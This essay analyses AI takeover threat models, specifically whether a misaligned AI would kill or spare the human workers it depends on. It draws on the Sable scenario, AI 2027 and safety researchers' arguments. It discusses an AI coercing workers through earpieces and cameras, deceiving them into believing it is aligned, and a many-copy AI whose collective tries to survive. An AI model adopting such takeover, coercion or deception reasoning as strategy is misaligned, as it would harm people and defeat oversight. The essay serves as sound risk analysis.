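The political half of Sable's plan is easier to believe. A robot that fills a dead worker's job puts nobody out of work, so unions and voters have less reason to object. But a shortage of workers does not make robots more capable. Tesla has struggled to build a durable robot hand despite badly wanting one, and an epidemic might kill some of the engineers working on the problem.

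In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls the epidemic needlessly dramatic, arguing that people would hand the economy over to AI anyway because it made business sense. That is roughly what happens in *AI 2027*, which he helped to write, so he is not a neutral judge. Samsung's plan for factories without workers supports his argument, because it needed no epidemic. If he is right, Sable kills hundreds of millions of people, and risks being discovered, to get something that companies would soon have given it. Its remaining reason would be speed, which matters if a rival AI is close behind.

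Yudkowsky and Soares call the story one arbitrary route among many to the same end, and don't claim that events would go this way (*Why did you pick this setup?*, on the book's website). In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, also on the website, they say they chose an "especially slow and comprehensible" scenario so that readers could follow it. The book's larger argument doesn't depend on this plot being realistic. According to a review in Lawfare, that argument is unproven, partly because a misaligned AI might not succeed in overthrowing humanity.

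In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt also writes that less powerful AIs would probably kill a larger share of people during a takeover, because they would have more trouble winning without doing so. Failed attempts could kill many people as well. Excluding scenarios where later industrial growth causes extinction, he guesses that the struggle for power would kill about a quarter of humanity on average, with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. By those estimates, four-fifths of the expected deaths come from outcomes that leave survivors.

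Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar point in a reply to Soares's LessWrong post *But why would the AI kill us?* He writes that a weak AI might threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out its threats. A weak AI is also the most likely to need human workers. So an AI's dependence on people may make extinction unlikely in the same period when it has the most to gain from killing some of them.

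### How many deaths the workforce could absorb

An AI that killed a tenth of humanity would still have plenty of workers, but it might lose some skills altogether. Suppose a process in a chip factory depends on *n* experts, and each of them independently has a probability *m* of dying. The chance that all of them die is

*m*^*n*.

The results below are illustrative, since the number of experts is invented and real deaths would not be so random.

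| Experts who know the process | All die if 10% of people die | All die if 50% of people die | All die if 90% of people die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 12.5% | 73% |
| 10 | almost never | 0.1% | 35% |

If an AI relied on 1,000 processes, each known to only three experts, it could expect to lose about one of them at 10 percent mortality, 125 at 50 percent and 729 at 90 percent. Survivors in related jobs might be able to reconstruct one lost process, but they would have much more trouble with 125, especially if each loss delayed several other processes.

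Often a single survivor would not be enough. Imagine a power station with 20 operators that needs at least 12 to cover its shifts. If each operator has a 10 percent chance of dying, the chance that fewer than 12 survive is less than one in 10,000. If each has a 50 percent chance of dying, it is about three in four.

Deaths in a real epidemic or war would cluster, because people who work together often live near each other and face the same dangers. If three experts always lived or died together, a 10 percent death rate would give a 10 percent chance of losing the process, a hundred times the figure in the table. An AI that controlled medical treatment, as Sable does, could try to save the people it needed, but it would have to know who they were. A company's records might list a technician's job title without showing that she is the only person who can make a certain machine work.

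Work can also stop while most workers are still alive, as the friars on Hispaniola feared during the smallpox epidemic. Survivors may be ill, caring for relatives, or too frightened to come in. An AI planning to lose a tenth of its workforce might temporarily lose half, and a power grid can fail in hours.

The damage would therefore grow much faster than the number of deaths. An AI that needed people might well survive killing a tenth of them. Killing half would be risky, and killing nine-tenths would be almost as dangerous to the AI as killing everyone, unless it could reliably choose who survived.

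### Forcing people to work

The fewer workers an AI needed, the more practical it would be to keep them by force. Cotra and Lee both think an AI could direct people without special skills. Cotra described workers wearing earpieces and head-mounted cameras, doing simple physical jobs as the AI instructed them. Lee said an AI could in theory run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything people do. Such an AI would not need to spare experts, because it would already have their knowledge.

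Lee thinks running a society through earpieces would take tens of millions of people rather than thousands, because the remaining jobs would be so scattered. He also hopes people would refuse to live that way.

Lee also argued that by the time an AI needed only a thousand human workers, it could use bad robots instead. Even if each robot broke down every week, the AI could keep 1,000 humanoids running by repairing or replacing them. Replacing them all weekly would take 52,000 a year, about as many as manufacturers were expected to ship in 2026. If Lee is right, a small captive workforce would be useful only for a short time, or only for jobs that robots were too clumsy to do at all.

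An AI could coerce workers more easily in some ways than colonial mine owners could. The owners could not easily judge skilled work underground, while an AI could judge much more of it by watching through every worker's camera. Sable hardly needs guards, because people who leave its care lose their treatment.

But a few resentful workers could do far more damage in a data center than in a silver mine. Suppose an AI depends on 3,000 captives, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of sabotaging something essential. The chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 95 percent. The AI could keep captives away from the most sensitive equipment, but that is also where it would most need human workers.

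An AI that needed willing workers might also have to spare their families and friends. People whose children it has killed may refuse to work for it whatever it threatens, and other parents may demand that their children be kept safe. If it needed 30 million willing workers and each insisted on the safety of 20 relatives and friends, it would have to spare up to 600 million other people, many of whom would do no useful work for it. If it needed only a few thousand workers, the same demand would protect fewer than 100,000 others.

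An AI with control of the economy could pay people to work. The builders in *AI 2027* take their jobs for the money, and Critch and Tsimerman imagine AI-run companies whose employees follow polite instructions all day and feel demoralized by it. An AI that expects to own everything later gives up little by paying them. Cotra mentions "willing defectors" alongside coerced people, perhaps because a small group that hoped to do well under an AI government might work harder than prisoners.

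Even if they are paid, workers may realize that they have bargaining power only until the robots are ready, and that an AI that cared nothing for them would have no reason to keep its promises afterward. They would then try to delay the robots or ask for guarantees the AI could not easily break. An AI would therefore have reason to convince them that it was aligned (that it shared human goals) or that their jobs would last. In *AI 2027*, nearly everyone believes the AI is aligned until it kills them.

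### Fear of people and of rival AIs

A cornered AI might gamble on killing its workers, but people could make this less likely by leaving it an alternative. An AI that believed it would survive in storage, or get some of what it wanted by cooperating, would have more to lose by killing everyone.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that even after an AI had won, it would still have a reason to kill people, because those who had built one superintelligence could build another. He thinks killing them would be easier than defending against whatever they built next. Someone in the discussion replied that an advanced AI society could assign several AI police to every human using almost none of its resources.

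An AI that still needed workers would not have the resources for that many police robots, but it would not need them. Very few companies can make advanced chips, so it could watch or sabotage those companies and leave everyone else alone. Sable tries this first, and turns to the epidemic partly because it can't reach some military laboratories. Killing many people is also an unreliable way to stop an existing rival, since the rival's computers may keep running.

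Competition between AIs could still be more dangerous to people than an AI's fear of people. Christiano considers competition the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. He writes that growing a couple of days faster barely changes what AIs as a whole can eventually have, but it can give one AI a much larger share.

Suppose two AIs run an economy that produces 100 units and split the output equally. If one seizes farmland for its own factories, some workers starve and production falls to 90, but that AI gets 60 percent of it, or 54 units. The other gets 36. If both seize farmland, production falls to 80 and they get 40 each. Each AI does better by taking the land whatever the other does (54 instead of 50, or 40 instead of 36), so both take it and end up with 40 units each instead of 50.

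The result changes if the AIs cannot survive without the workers. Suppose that when both take farmland, so many people starve that production stops. An AI that sees its rival taking land will then hold back, because it gets 36 units by holding back and none by taking land too. Dependence on workers would discourage the AIs from ruining the economy together, but each would still want to take the land first, and they could easily misjudge each other.

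Soares replied to Christiano that he does not particularly expect drawn-out fights, because a single AI would probably gain a decisive lead. The AIs might also make a deal. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems jointly design a successor that will carry out their compromise, and each checks that the other is installing it. If either side cheats partway through, the successor will fight back with the machines it already controls on that side.

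One participant in the discussion of Soares's post compared rival AIs to colonial powers, which subjugated the people they colonized even while constantly at war with one another. Peace between AIs would protect workers from the damage of a race between them, but it might also help the AIs take over, which would be bad for the workers once robots could replace them.

### Mistakes and short-term goals

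An AI could also kill the people it needed because it overestimated its ability to manage without them. This becomes more likely as the number of AIs grows. Suppose 100 misaligned AIs each have the means to kill most of humanity, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it can manage without people. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 87 percent. The AI that acts will tend to be one of the most overconfident.

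Greater ability should reduce such errors, since an AI skilled enough to threaten humanity would presumably be good at planning. But an AI that planned attacks well could still badly misjudge its ability to maintain a power grid. Another participant in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* suggested that the first AI to try to kill everyone may be too weak to succeed. A failed attempt would warn the survivors, though many people might have died.

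AIs may also care too little about the distant future. Suppose an AI's workers bring it benefits worth *v* every year, and that it values anything a year away at 1/(1 + *r*) of what it would be worth now, where *r* is its discount rate. The workers' labor, if it continued forever, would be worth *v*/*r* to the AI. Killing them for an immediate gain *g* then pays whenever

*g* > *v*/*r*.

If killing its workers would gain an AI the equivalent of three years of their labor, its choice depends on its discount rate. At 10 percent, it values their future labor at ten years' worth and spares them, but at 50 percent, it values that labor at two years' worth and kills them. An encomendero whose grant was about to expire reasoned in much the same way about the Taíno.

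Impatience would also make a takeover less attractive. If winning power takes two and a half years, as in the later part of *AI 2027*, an AI with a 10 percent annual discount rate would value that power at 79 percent of its full value, while one with a 50 percent rate would value it at 36 percent. In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs would be more willing to accept deals from humans. So the AIs with the least interest in preserving their workers would often have less interest in seizing power too. This argument is reasonable for AIs that plan a long takeover, but it doesn't apply to an AI that someone has given weapons and a task due within days.

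Parts of a single AI system may even plan over different horizons. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine an AI made of hundreds of thousands of copies. Individual copies do not mind being switched off, because this happens routinely in research, but the group as a whole tries to survive and expand. The group would have reason to keep human workers alive for as long as it needed them. A single copy absorbed in its own task might not consider how the workers' deaths would affect the other copies.

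### Deaths as a side effect of industry

When colonists on Hispaniola moved Taíno men from the fields to the gold mines, the Taíno starved, though the colonists had not intended it. Critch and Tsimerman describe a similar scenario in which robots gradually take nearly every job, gain legal rights and become the main buyers of what the economy produces. Landowners in more and more regions can then earn more from solar panels and other equipment for machines than from crops. Food runs short, pollution that is harmless to robots gets worse, and most people die within a few years of the world giving up farming, although nobody intends to kill them.

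In this story, robots take over almost all the work before the famine begins, so the story alone does not contradict the claim that an AI's need for labor protects people. But starvation could start earlier among people whose labor nobody needed. Suppose a hectare of land feeds ten people and would earn its owner $5,000 a year with solar panels on it. A farmer will keep growing food there only if the ten people can pay at least $500 each per year on top of the cost of farming. Technicians who repair data centers can easily pay that, but a family that has lost its income to machines may not be able to, and AI's need for technicians would not help the family.

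Even the needed workers might not be safe if many separate AIs were running the economy. Let each of *n* AIs have the option of a project that earns it *g* but harms the workers they all rely on, at a total cost of *L* spread equally among them. Each will go ahead if

*g* > *L*/*n*.

If 20 AIs share losses equally, a project that earns its owner 10 and costs the group 100 looks profitable to the owner, who bears only 5 of the cost. But if all 20 run such projects, each earns 10 and loses 100. Each may foresee this and still be unable to prevent it alone. The premise that the agent controls whether the deaths happen then fails, even though each AI needs the workers and wants them alive.

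Ordinary remedies for this kind of problem include protecting farmland, taxing the owners of robots, and paying everyone an income. In *AI 2027*, governments advised by AI are generous to people who lose their jobs, which costs little because the economy is growing so fast. These remedies depend on someone with power wanting to use them. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, humans protest, but by then they are a minority of both voters and workers.

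AIs that could coordinate would also lose little by keeping the planet livable. Christiano guesses that it would delay their industrial expansion by about a month. A single AI that still needed millions of workers would have a strong practical reason to accept that delay, but twenty competing AIs might each refuse it because the other nineteen could get ahead in a month.
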